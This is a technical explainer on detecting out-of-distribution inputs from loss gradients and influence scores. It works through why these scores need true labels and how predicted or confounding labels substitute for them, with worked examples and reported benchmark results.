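# Gradient-based out-of-distribution detection without labels

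## What do loss gradients and influence scores measure, and what must an out-of-distribution detector do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that do not come from the distribution of its training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). A network trained to read handwritten digits returns a digit for any image, including a photograph of a cat or random noise, often with high confidence. An OOD detector scores how anomalous each input is to the model, so that a person or a fallback system can handle the doubtful ones.

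Some of the candidate scores are computed from gradients, the derivatives used to train a neural network. A gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better, so a strange input could plausibly produce an unusually large gradient, or one that points in an unusual direction. Researchers already have well-developed tools based on gradients, such as influence functions, but these tools need labelled examples, in which each input comes with its correct answer. An input met in deployment has no label, and an OOD input may have no correct label at all, as when a digit classifier is given a picture of a cat. Researchers have tried several ways to work around the missing label, and each measures something slightly different.

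### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier takes an input x and returns one raw score, or logit, for each of its C classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, split the computation into two parts, as is common in this field: an encoder turns the input into a vector of features, and a final linear layer turns the features into logits. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

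p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training also needs a measure of error, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy loss, ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

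The loss gradient is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the model's parameters. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, so it may have billions of entries for a large network. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, subtracts a small multiple of this vector from the parameters at every step. The vector's length therefore indicates how much one step on this example would change the model, and its direction which parameters would change.

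One can also differentiate the same loss with respect to the input. That gradient has one entry per pixel or word feature and shows which parts of the input the loss is sensitive to. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts word heatmaps, which explain a language model's prediction by parts of the input, with influence functions, which trace it back to training examples. Influence functions and the related gradient-norm scores use gradients with respect to the parameters.

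### The influence formula

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where work by Cook and others in the 1970s and 1980s made them a standard diagnostic. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning to find how a trained model would have differed if one training example had been weighted slightly more or removed. Retraining the model once per example would answer this but takes too much computation for a large dataset, so the influence function estimates the answer from derivatives.

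Let w* be the parameters that minimise the average training loss. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one example z. The minimum moves. At any minimum the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so at the new one the gradient of the original training loss and ε times the gradient of z must cancel. A first-order expansion around w* then gives the shift in the parameters as −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The chain rule converts this shift into a change in any quantity φ that depends on the parameters. Such a quantity is an observable. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of z on φ is

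−∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇ℓ(z; w*) is the loss gradient of the upweighted example, and with the minus sign it gives the direction in which that example pulls the parameters. H⁻¹ corrects this pull for the rest of the training data. It shrinks movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because a small move there would harm the fit to many other examples, and enlarges movement where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. Finally, ∇φ(w*) measures how much the observable changes as the parameters move in each direction.

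The observable is usually the loss on a test example. A positive score then means that extra weight on z would raise the test loss, so z is harmful to that prediction, and a negative score means that z is helpful (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). For example, if a model has one parameter, the gradient is 2 for the training example and 3 for the test example, and the curvature H is 4, then the influence is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5. An extra weight of 0.01 on the training example therefore lowers the test loss by about 0.015. If the two gradients had opposite signs, the same extra weight would raise the test loss by about 0.015.

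Koh and Liang also worked out the formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In that case, one factor in the formula grows with the training example's loss, so badly fitted outliers can dominate the parameters. This is one reason to hope that influence is related to anomaly.

The derivation assumes that w* minimises the training loss and that the loss is strictly convex, so that H has an inverse. Deep networks violate both assumptions. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that the classical formula is strictly speaking undefined for deep networks, because their Hessians are not invertible. Their alternative replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance between losses under random perturbation of the parameters. The common remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. Koh and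 Liang tried this on a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training points, the predicted changes in test loss correlated well (0.86) with the changes they saw after removing each point and training further. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, found that influence scores cleanly separated wrongly labelled examples from ordinary ones on a linear problem, but that the two groups' scores were mixed together on a toy problem with a curved class boundary.

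### TracIn, self-influence and gradient norms

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the course that training actually took. Whenever gradient descent uses a training example z, the parameters move by −η ∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size. To first order, this step lowers the loss on a test example z′ by η times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Summing over all the steps that used z gives the part of the fall in test loss that z accounts for. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version takes a handful of saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, w₁ to w_k:

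TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z; wᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z′; wᵢ)

The dot product of two gradients is large and positive when both are long and point the same way, so a training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. A positive TracIn score marks a helpful example, the reverse of Koh and Liang's sign convention. Pruthi and colleagues note that the sum is also meaningful for an example that was never in the training set, as an estimate of the effect it would have had if it had been used in training at those checkpoints. This matters for OOD detection because a new input can then be scored, provided that it has a loss.

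Self-influence is the influence of an example on its own loss. Setting z′ equal to z turns the TracIn sum into Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(z; wᵢ)‖², a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The classical formula becomes −∇ℓ(z; w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*), the negative of a squared gradient length that gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves less. Self-influence is large in magnitude when training on an example would greatly reduce its loss, which tends to happen when the remaining data do little to help the model fit it.

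Gradient-norm scores are simpler still and keep only the gradient's length. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) define the GraNd score of a training example as its gradient norm at a given point in training, averaged over random starting weights and orderings of the data. They also propose EL2N, a substitute that takes less compute. It is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In their experiments, EL2N approximates GraNd well after the first few passes through the data.

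### What researchers built these tools for

Koh and Liang used influence functions for their original purpose, tracing predictions to training data, in a hospital example that involved a shift in the data. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the dataset. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many of the children in the test set. For one misjudged child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times those of the next most influential patients. Koh and Liang correctly traced the error to these four children, but they started with a child whose true outcome was on record, so they already knew the model was wrong.

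Self-influence is mainly used to find mislabelled examples. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a tenth of the training emails for a spam filter and checked emails in order of self-influence. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first. Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They relabelled a tenth of the training images with the wrong class to which the model gave the highest probability. The top 20% of the TracIn self-influence ranking contained more than 80% of these errors. The top 20% ranked by classical influence functions, which were practical to compute only for the last layer, contained less than half.

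Using their EL2N scores from early in training, averaged over ten runs, Paul and colleagues could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. An earlier version of their paper also reported success with GraNd scores from before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) uncovered a software bug that had produced this result, and Paul and colleagues withdrew the claim.

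All of this work uses labelled data, and the scores used to find mislabelled examples detect disagreement between the label and the model. The "outlier gradients" of Chhabra and colleagues come from harmful training examples, many of them mislabelled, not from unfamiliar test inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) states that influence functions, in their original setting, need true labels for both the training examples and the query.

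### The detection task

An OOD detector receives only one input x, without a label. It computes one score and flags the input if the score lies beyond a threshold fixed in advance. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, named the task and introduced much of the method for evaluating it. They also showed that a model's confidence cannot be taken at face value, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The top probability still helped distinguish digits from noise, because it was higher for the digit in 90% of random pairs of a real digit and a noise image.

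Data can depart from the training distribution in two ways that call for different treatment. Semantic shift brings in inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, such as letters of the alphabet shown to a digit classifier, so they have no correct label. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not the classes or the correct label for each input, although the detector doesn't have that label. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a film-review classifier under covariate shift by giving it reviews of consumer products, which are still either favourable or unfavourable. Whether a detector should flag covariate shift is less clear, because the model may still be answering correctly.

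Two metrics dominate the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random ID input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that slip through as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. (The "false positives" in the name are OOD inputs, because the convention treats ID as the positive class.)

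Suppose that a detector gives 20 ID inputs the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. To accept 95% of them it must accept 19, so it flags everything that scores above 19. Two detectors that agree on these ID inputs may still differ on five OOD inputs:

| Detector | Scores of the five OOD inputs | ID–OOD pairs in the right order | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
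| A | 10.5, 15.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 | 82 of 100 | 0.82 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| B | 2.5, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 82 of 100 | 0.82 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

By AUROC they are equal. In use, detector A would let through three times as many OOD inputs as detector B.

Scores also depend heavily on the choice of OOD data, so benchmarks often separate near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training set, from far-OOD data, which hardly resemble it. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector with a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

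Any new detector has to compete with some simple baselines. The oldest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability, which treats an input as suspect when the model's top class has a low probability. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), is −log Σ exp(f_k) in its basic form, where f_k are the logits, and high values are suspect. It retains the overall size of the logits, which softmax cancels out. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the input's features lie from the closest features of the training examples. No single score is best everywhere, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the rankings as unstable across datasets, architectures and training methods. But these baselines take little compute. The first two need only one forward pass through the network, whereas a loss gradient also needs a backward pass and a loss to differentiate.

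## Why does a loss gradient need the true label?

The label enters a loss gradient only through the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, then carries the label's effect to every parameter in the network. A short derivation shows what the label contributes and how much of the gradient we can compute without it.

### The residual

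Start with the cross-entropy loss and write it in terms of the logits:

ℓ = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σ_j exp(f_j)

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, f_k. The second term gives exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j), which is the softmax probability p_k. The first term gives −1 if k is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. Collected into one vector, the derivatives are

∂ℓ/∂f = p − e_y

where p holds the predicted probabilities and e_y is the one-hot label. This vector is the residual. For the earlier example with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the residual is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) if the first class is correct and (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) if the third is.

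In the final linear layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, f_k = Σ_j W_kj h_j + b_k, where h is the feature vector. By the chain rule, the derivative for the weight W_kj is the k-th entry of the residual times h_j. The gradient of the weight matrix therefore contains every product of a residual entry and a feature. Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, splits into two factors:

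‖∇_W ℓ‖₁ = ‖p − e_y‖₁ · ‖h‖₁ = 2(1 − p_y) · ‖h‖₁

The factor 2(1 − p_y) arises because the labelled entry of the residual has size 1 − p_y, and the other entries are the probabilities of the remaining classes, which also add up to 1 − p_y. The features depend only on the input and the model, so the label affects the norm only by determining which probability is p_y. Since p_y = exp(−ℓ), the norm also equals 2(1 − exp(−ℓ)) · ‖h‖₁, which increases with the loss when the size of the features is fixed.

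The same structure holds for the whole network. If ∇f_k is the gradient of the k-th logit with respect to all the parameters, then

∇ℓ = Σ_k p_k ∇f_k − ∇f_y

An unlabelled input supplies everything in this formula except the index y. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split inside the network. The gradient of a linear layer combines the layer's input activations, which depend on the image's content, with an error signal whose direction depends on the label. A cat photograph labelled "dog" has the activations of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its gradient resembles neither a typical cat's nor a typical dog's.

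### Three inputs and their possible labels

Take a classifier with three classes and three inputs, A, B and C. The model is almost certain about A, fairly confident about B and undecided about C. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ‖h‖₁ = 1 for each. The last-layer gradient norm is then 2(1 − p_y):

| Input | Predicted probabilities | Norm if the label is class 1 | Norm if it is class 2 | Norm if it is class 3 |
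|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.004 | 1.998 | 1.998 |
| B | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| C | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

For B the norm is 0.20, 1.84 or 1.96, depending on the label. The label changes the norm most when the model is most confident. For A the largest possible norm is about 500 times the smallest, while for C it is 1.25 times the smallest.

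The order of the inputs by gradient size also depends on the label. If all three belong to class 1, C has the largest gradient and A the smallest. If all three belong to class 2, the order is reversed. A detector that flags large gradients would therefore flag C first in one case and A first in the other, although the inputs and the model are the same.

### The label can reverse an influence score

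An influence score multiplies two gradients, so it depends on two labels. Changing the label of the deployed input can turn a helpful training example into a harmful one.

Suppose the model gives a training point probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and the point's true label is class 1. Its residual is then (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). In the last layer, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the residuals times the dot product of the feature vectors. Let the feature product be 1 and the Hessian be the identity matrix, so that only the residuals matter.

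- If B's label is class 1, its residual is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), and the product is 0.030 + 0.016 + 0.002 = 0.048.
- If B's label is class 2, its residual is (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), and the product is −0.270 − 0.184 + 0.002 = −0.452.

In Koh and Liang's convention, the influence is the negative of this product. The training point slightly helps B in the first case (−0.048) and clearly harms it in the second (+0.452). The effects differ because extra weight on a class 1 example with similar features raises the probability of class 1 for B, which lowers the loss on B only if class 1 is correct.

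Koh and Liang's closed formula for logistic regression shows how the scores of training examples depend on the test label. With the two classes coded as +1 and −1, the formula contains the product of the training label and the test label, and the probability that the model gives to the class other than the test label. If the model gives class +1 a probability of 0.9, changing the test label from +1 to −1 raises this probability factor from 0.1 to 0.9. Every training example's score then changes sign and becomes nine times as large in magnitude, so the examples ranked most helpful become the most harmful. The test label affects the scores only through the test gradient. The Hessian in this formula contains no labels, although it depends on the training labels through the fitted parameters.

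Changing the label can't change the sign of self-influence, which is a squared length up to a fixed sign, but it can change its size. With the same simplifications, the squared length of B's gradient is 0.017 if the label is class 1 and 1.66 if it is class 2, nearly a hundred times as large.

### An unknown label and a nonexistent one

Needing a label causes three problems for OOD detection. The label may be unknown, or it may not exist. Even with a correct label, the score is ambiguous, because a large gradient shows only that the input and its label fit poorly, which can happen for several reasons besides an unfamiliar input.

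Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed using the size of a training update to measure how unfamiliar an input is to the model, but the true label needed to compute that update was unknown. They note that one could compute a gradient for every class, but that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. With a thousand classes, each input needs a thousand gradients, and nothing indicates which one is right. They used an artificial label instead, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the class the model predicts.

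Guessing the label is also hardest to justify where it matters most. Input A has a true-label norm of 0.004 if the model is right and 1.998 if it is wrong. Choosing correctly between these values requires already knowing whether to trust the prediction. Under covariate shift, however, as when a camera produces darker pictures than those in the training set, the correct label is only unknown, and an annotator could still supply it.

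Under semantic shift, an annotator can't supply a true label from the model's classes. A digit classifier has no output for "cat", so there is no p_y to put into the loss. Choosing one of the ten digits makes the gradient computable, but its size then depends on an arbitrary choice, as the table shows for input B. With an all-zero target, the loss and its gradient are zero for every input, because cross-entropy for a general target t is −Σ_k t_k log p_k. Adding a "none of the above" class would provide a label, but the model would need a new output and training examples for it.

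### What a large score means when the label is known

If every input came with a label, a large gradient norm or self-influence would usually mean that the model gave that label a low probability. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) interprets high self-influence as a sign that an example is surprising or difficult to fit. This can happen with a wrong label on an ordinary image, or with a correct label on an image that is ambiguous or rare but valid. If the label of input B is class 2, the norm is 1.84 in all of these cases.

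Most of the evidence comes from training sets with wrong labels, many of them introduced deliberately by the researchers, and scores that use the labels often do well on these sets. One experiment in *f-INE* (2025) used MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels changed at random. Ranking the images by self-influence found the errors about equally well with the paper's method and with TracIn. The paper's method did better than classical influence functions by 3.83% on average.

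To test self-influence, Zhu and Cangelosi first replaced 10% of the training labels with wrong ones, retrained the model and counted how many of these errors appeared in the top 10% to 50% of the ranking. Then they ranked the original MNIST training images and examined the top 20 by eye. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including images labelled "3" that look more like malformed 8s, and a barely legible "2". The sample is small, and the judgements are the researchers' own. All 20 images come from the training set, so they are ID by definition and an OOD detector would be wrong to flag any of them, although the list may be useful for cleaning the dataset.

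In Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, the label errors affect only one class. The researchers kept the 4s and 9s from MNIST, about 5,900 training images of each, and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small network on these data, then computed each training image's average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. At a threshold of 0.5, almost 90% of the relabelled images were flagged (roughly 1,070 of 1,190), compared with 0.40% of the others (about 40).

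The method worked less well on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, to negative. The relabelled scans again tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labelled scans. For one misclassified test scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had a changed label. They consider this more than chance would produce, but ten scans are too few to establish it. They suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structure of the X-rays and that their Hessian, which covered only the last layer, may have been too crude. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, so a high score could reflect either an unusual image or a wrong label.

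Chhabra and colleagues' outlier gradient analysis comes closest in form to an OOD detector. It collects the loss gradients of all the training examples and runs an ordinary outlier detector on them. On their toy problem with a curved class boundary, 20 of the 250 training points had wrong labels, so calling every point correctly labelled would be right for 92% of them. The method classified 96% to 98% of the points correctly as mislabelled or not, while the competing methods reached 82% to 90%.

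Removing the flagged points had less consistent effects. Removing those flagged by an isolation forest, a detector that looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, raised the classifier's test accuracy from 90% to 96%. Removing those flagged by a simple threshold on gradient length lowered it to 87%, even though the threshold had been slightly better at finding the wrong labels. Chhabra and colleagues also used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest variant, about 40% of the labels are wrong, and removing the 5% of training images with the most unusual gradients raised accuracy from 82.3% to as much as 84.2%. On CIFAR-100N, the counterpart with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 57.4% to as much as 61.4%.

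None of these studies tests whether the scores find unfamiliar inputs. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested this in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, using self-influence and three scores based on influence over a clean validation set. They planted several kinds of faulty data in training sets, usually as 10% of the examples, and computed influence with TracIn on the last layer. Self-influence was the best of the four scores at finding randomly mislabelled examples, but it did worse when errors were few or confined to one class.

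Myrtakis and colleagues added images from one class of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, to MNIST and gave them a randomly chosen digit as their label. They contaminated Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the same way. The networks learned to assign the foreign images to their arbitrary class with 100% accuracy, and none of the four scores could separate them from the clean images. The scores also missed images corrupted with stripes or changes in brightness.

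In another test, on tabular data, the researchers made one class rare. The models misclassified almost all examples of this class, and these examples had higher self-influence than average. Even so, self-influence summed over training barely detected them on the two datasets with more than two classes. It worked better early in training, and on one of these two datasets it detected all the rare examples after the first pass through the data.

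The networks were trained on these examples, so they could learn to fit them. OOD inputs in deployment are not in the training set, so their gradients under an arbitrary label might still be large. The experiment does show that a small labelled gradient doesn't prove an input is ordinary, because a model can fit a strange input to a label as easily as a normal one.

Memorisation weakens even the detection of wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier for 40 passes through the noisiest variant of CIFAR-10N and measured AUROC with wrong labels as the anomalies. After two passes, the loss alone separated wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.98. After 40, when the model predicted 99% of the wrong labels itself, the AUROC had fallen to 0.76 for the loss and 0.75 for both the gradient norm and self-influence. The last-layer formula would suggest this close agreement, since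 all three scores shrink as p_y approaches 1.

Li and colleagues recovered most of the lost signal by ignoring the gradient's length. Their method records how an example's gradient is spread over the weights, then compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class. It replaces the example's label with the closest other class, recomputes the gradient and flags the example if the new label fits better. The method reached an AUROC of 0.965 on the same model. The paper is a preliminary version. The method needs labels for both the class averages and the comparison.

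### When labels arrive late

In some applications, the correct label arrives after the prediction. For example, a hospital learns within weeks whether a patient has been readmitted. The loss gradient can then be computed from the true label, and methods built for labelled data can be used without a substitute label. By then it is too late to withhold the prediction, but these methods can help explain an error and prevent later ones.

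The procedure of Jørgensen and colleagues already works like such an audit. It starts from test inputs that the model got wrong, according to their labels, and looks for the training examples that pushed the model towards those errors. Koh and Liang traced the hospital model's errors to four young patients in the same way. An auditor can also sort the newly labelled inputs by loss or gradient norm and examine those with the highest values. A person then has to decide whether each case is a wrong label, an ambiguous input or a kind of input that the training data lacked.

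Memorisation should be less of a problem here than in a training set, because the model has never trained on these inputs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, disagreement between predictions and labels gave a good estimate of the share of wrong labels, as long as the model had not yet fitted those wrong labels. A high average loss on late labels can also reveal changes that do not appear in the inputs.

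Labels that arrive late can also serve as a reference for future inputs. Chhabra and colleagues tried a version of their method for training and validation data that follow different distributions. They gave the outlier detector the gradients of labelled validation data as examples of normal data, and in preliminary experiments this version did better than the competing influence methods.

None of this helps under semantic shift, because the input has no correct label among the model's classes, no matter how long one waits. An annotator shown the picture of a cat can only say that it is not a digit. That answer already shows that the input is OOD, so the gradient is no longer needed.

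## What happens when a made-up label replaces the true one?

Backpropagation works with any target, correct or not. For any target t whose entries sum to 1, the cross-entropy gradient at the logits is p − t, the residual with t in place of the true one-hot label. Without a label, one can therefore pick a target, compute the gradient and check whether its size separates ID from OOD inputs. The meaning of a large gradient depends on the target. Researchers have mainly tried the model's predicted class and artificial labels that are the same for every input as targets.

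### The predicted label

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, p_max. Using this label in the last-layer formula gives a norm of 2(1 − p_max) · ‖h‖₁. For the three inputs from the earlier table, again with ‖h‖₁ = 1, the norm is 0.004 for A, 0.20 for B and 1.20 for C. A detector that flags large norms would flag C first.

The predicted label gives the smallest norm of any class label, because 1 − p_y is smallest when p_y is largest. It therefore gives the exact norm when the prediction is right and too small a norm when it is wrong. The error is greatest when a confident prediction is wrong.

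An OOD input that the model classifies confidently therefore looks like ID data. A noise image with a top probability of 91%, the average in Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, would have a norm of 0.18, slightly below that of B. If all inputs had features of the same size, the last-layer norm would rank them exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. Any advantage over that baseline must come from the features or from earlier layers.

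Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) looked for such an advantage in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. They trained ten small convolutional networks on the digits in EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, and computed the loss gradient for each test image using the predicted class as the label. They interpret a large gradient norm as "re-learning-stress", meaning that the network would need major changes to fit the prediction if it were true. They also recorded other gradient statistics, such as the smallest and largest entries. For comparison, they used the maximum softmax probability and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes.

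The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified digits from four other groups of images:

| Score | Misclassified digits | Handwritten letters | CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Entropy | 0.977 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.935 |
| Gradient norm (Euclidean) | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.983 | 0.911 |

The gradient norm matched the softmax probability on misclassified digits but did slightly worse on all three kinds of OOD input. None of the other gradient statistics beat entropy on OOD data either.

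Oberdiek and colleagues then gave the entropy and the gradient statistics of every layer to a second classifier, which learned to tell correct digit predictions from wrong ones. A regularised logistic regression raised the AUROC on letters from 0.884, for entropy alone, to 0.893. A small neural network reached only 0.806 on a mixture of five OOD datasets, where entropy alone reached 0.960. Adding 200 images of uniform noise to the network's training set, labelled as errors, raised its AUROC to 0.955, and adding 200 images each from two of the other OOD datasets raised it to 0.966. Much of this gain was on data similar to the added images. On notMNIST, a set of printed letters that the network never trained on, it reached 0.949, below entropy's 0.954.

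### Predicted labels in active learning

Researchers have used the same gradient for longer in active learning, where the task is to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label next. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019) introduced BADGE, which represents each unlabelled example by its last-layer gradient at the predicted label. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) writes this vector as one block per class, where each block is the features h multiplied by that class's entry of p − e_ŷ, and ŷ is the predicted label. BADGE then picks a batch with k-means++ seeding, a procedure that favours points far from those already picked. Long gradients tend to lie far from other points, so the batch contains examples that the model is unsure about and that differ from one another.

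The BADGE paper calls these gradients "hallucinated", and the "lower bounds" in its title are so named because the predicted label gives the smallest gradient norm of all the class labels. An underestimate does less harm in BADGE than in OOD detection, because the model only misses one chance to learn when BADGE skips an example that the model confidently misjudges, whereas a detector that makes the same mistake lets an anomalous input through.

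*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) uses BADGE to choose which new programs to label as malware detectors age, and extends it to models without gradients by fitting a linear softmax classifier as a stand-in. Gradients from made-up labels can also be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled test data. GDScore, a 2024 method described in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025), does this using the norm of the final layer's gradient, computed with the predicted label in place of the true one.

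### Confounding labels

Lee and AlRegib replaced the prediction with a label that was not used in training. They define this confounding label as a vector of zeros and ones with either no ones or at least two, so it assigns the input to no class or to several. In their experiments they used the vector of all ones, which assigns the input to every class.

They consider a classifier trained on dogs and horses that is given an unfamiliar label, such as "car". If the image shows a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label. If the image is unlike anything in the training data, the network must also learn new features, which should require a larger update. OOD inputs should therefore produce larger gradients than ID inputs. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a reason for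 avoiding the ordinary class labels. Those labels are suitable when the input can safely be assumed to be ID, but a detector has to determine whether it is.

The loss is also different. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With the usual sigmoid function, the probability of a yes for class k is σ(f_k) = 1/(1 + exp(−f_k)), where f_k is the logit. For the all-ones label, averaged over the C classes, the gradient at that logit is

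(σ(f_k) − 1) / C

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient's three entries are −0.04, −0.09 and −0.17. Adding 5 to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, but it shrinks the entries to −0.0003, −0.0008 and −0.0022. This gradient therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, as the energy score does.

The formula doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs have larger gradients. A network that is sure of a familiar image may give one class a high logit and the others low ones, and every low logit produces a large gradient entry. Whether OOD inputs do have larger gradients depends on the features and the earlier layers, so it has to be tested. Lee and AlRegib trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on MNIST digits and compared gradient sizes on several datasets. The MNIST digits had clearly smaller gradients than photographs and house numbers in many layers, while the datasets'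 loss values overlapped.

Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The gap between ID and OOD gradients was smaller when the training data was more varied. Their explanation is that a network trained on varied images has features that also fit many unfamiliar images, so it would need to change less.

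For each input, the method computes the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights or biases in the network and joins these numbers into one vector. It then trains an auxiliary classifier, a small two-layer neural network, to separate the vectors of ID inputs from those of OOD inputs, instead of putting a threshold on one gradient norm.

In the 2020 paper, this classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 when the image network had trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and the OOD data were photographs. The 2023 paper covers more datasets and two network designs. Its results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 include the following AUROCs, with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, as a strong competitor:

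| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Confounding label with auxiliary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.921 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet (resized) | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.858 |

The method had the highest AUROC in 17 of 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. It was weakest where the OOD images resembled the training images. On CIFAR-100, whose small photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10, it did worse than even the maximum softmax probability.

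Lee and AlRegib also tested covariate shift by adding blur, noise, snow and other corruptions to ordinary images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the AUROC was above 0.99 even at the mildest of five levels. On traffic signs it varied much more. With added noise it rose from 0.50 (chance) at the mildest level to 0.95 at the most severe.

### Training the detector on OOD data

The auxiliary classifier needs examples of OOD gradients. In the 2020 experiments, Lee and AlRegib divided the gradient vectors of each pair of datasets into 40% for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The 2023 experiments used cross-validation, which rotates which data is used for training and testing. In both cases, the classifier that detects house numbers has already trained on other house numbers. The made-up label removes the need for class labels, but the auxiliary classifier still needs labels that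 mark each training example as ID or OOD.

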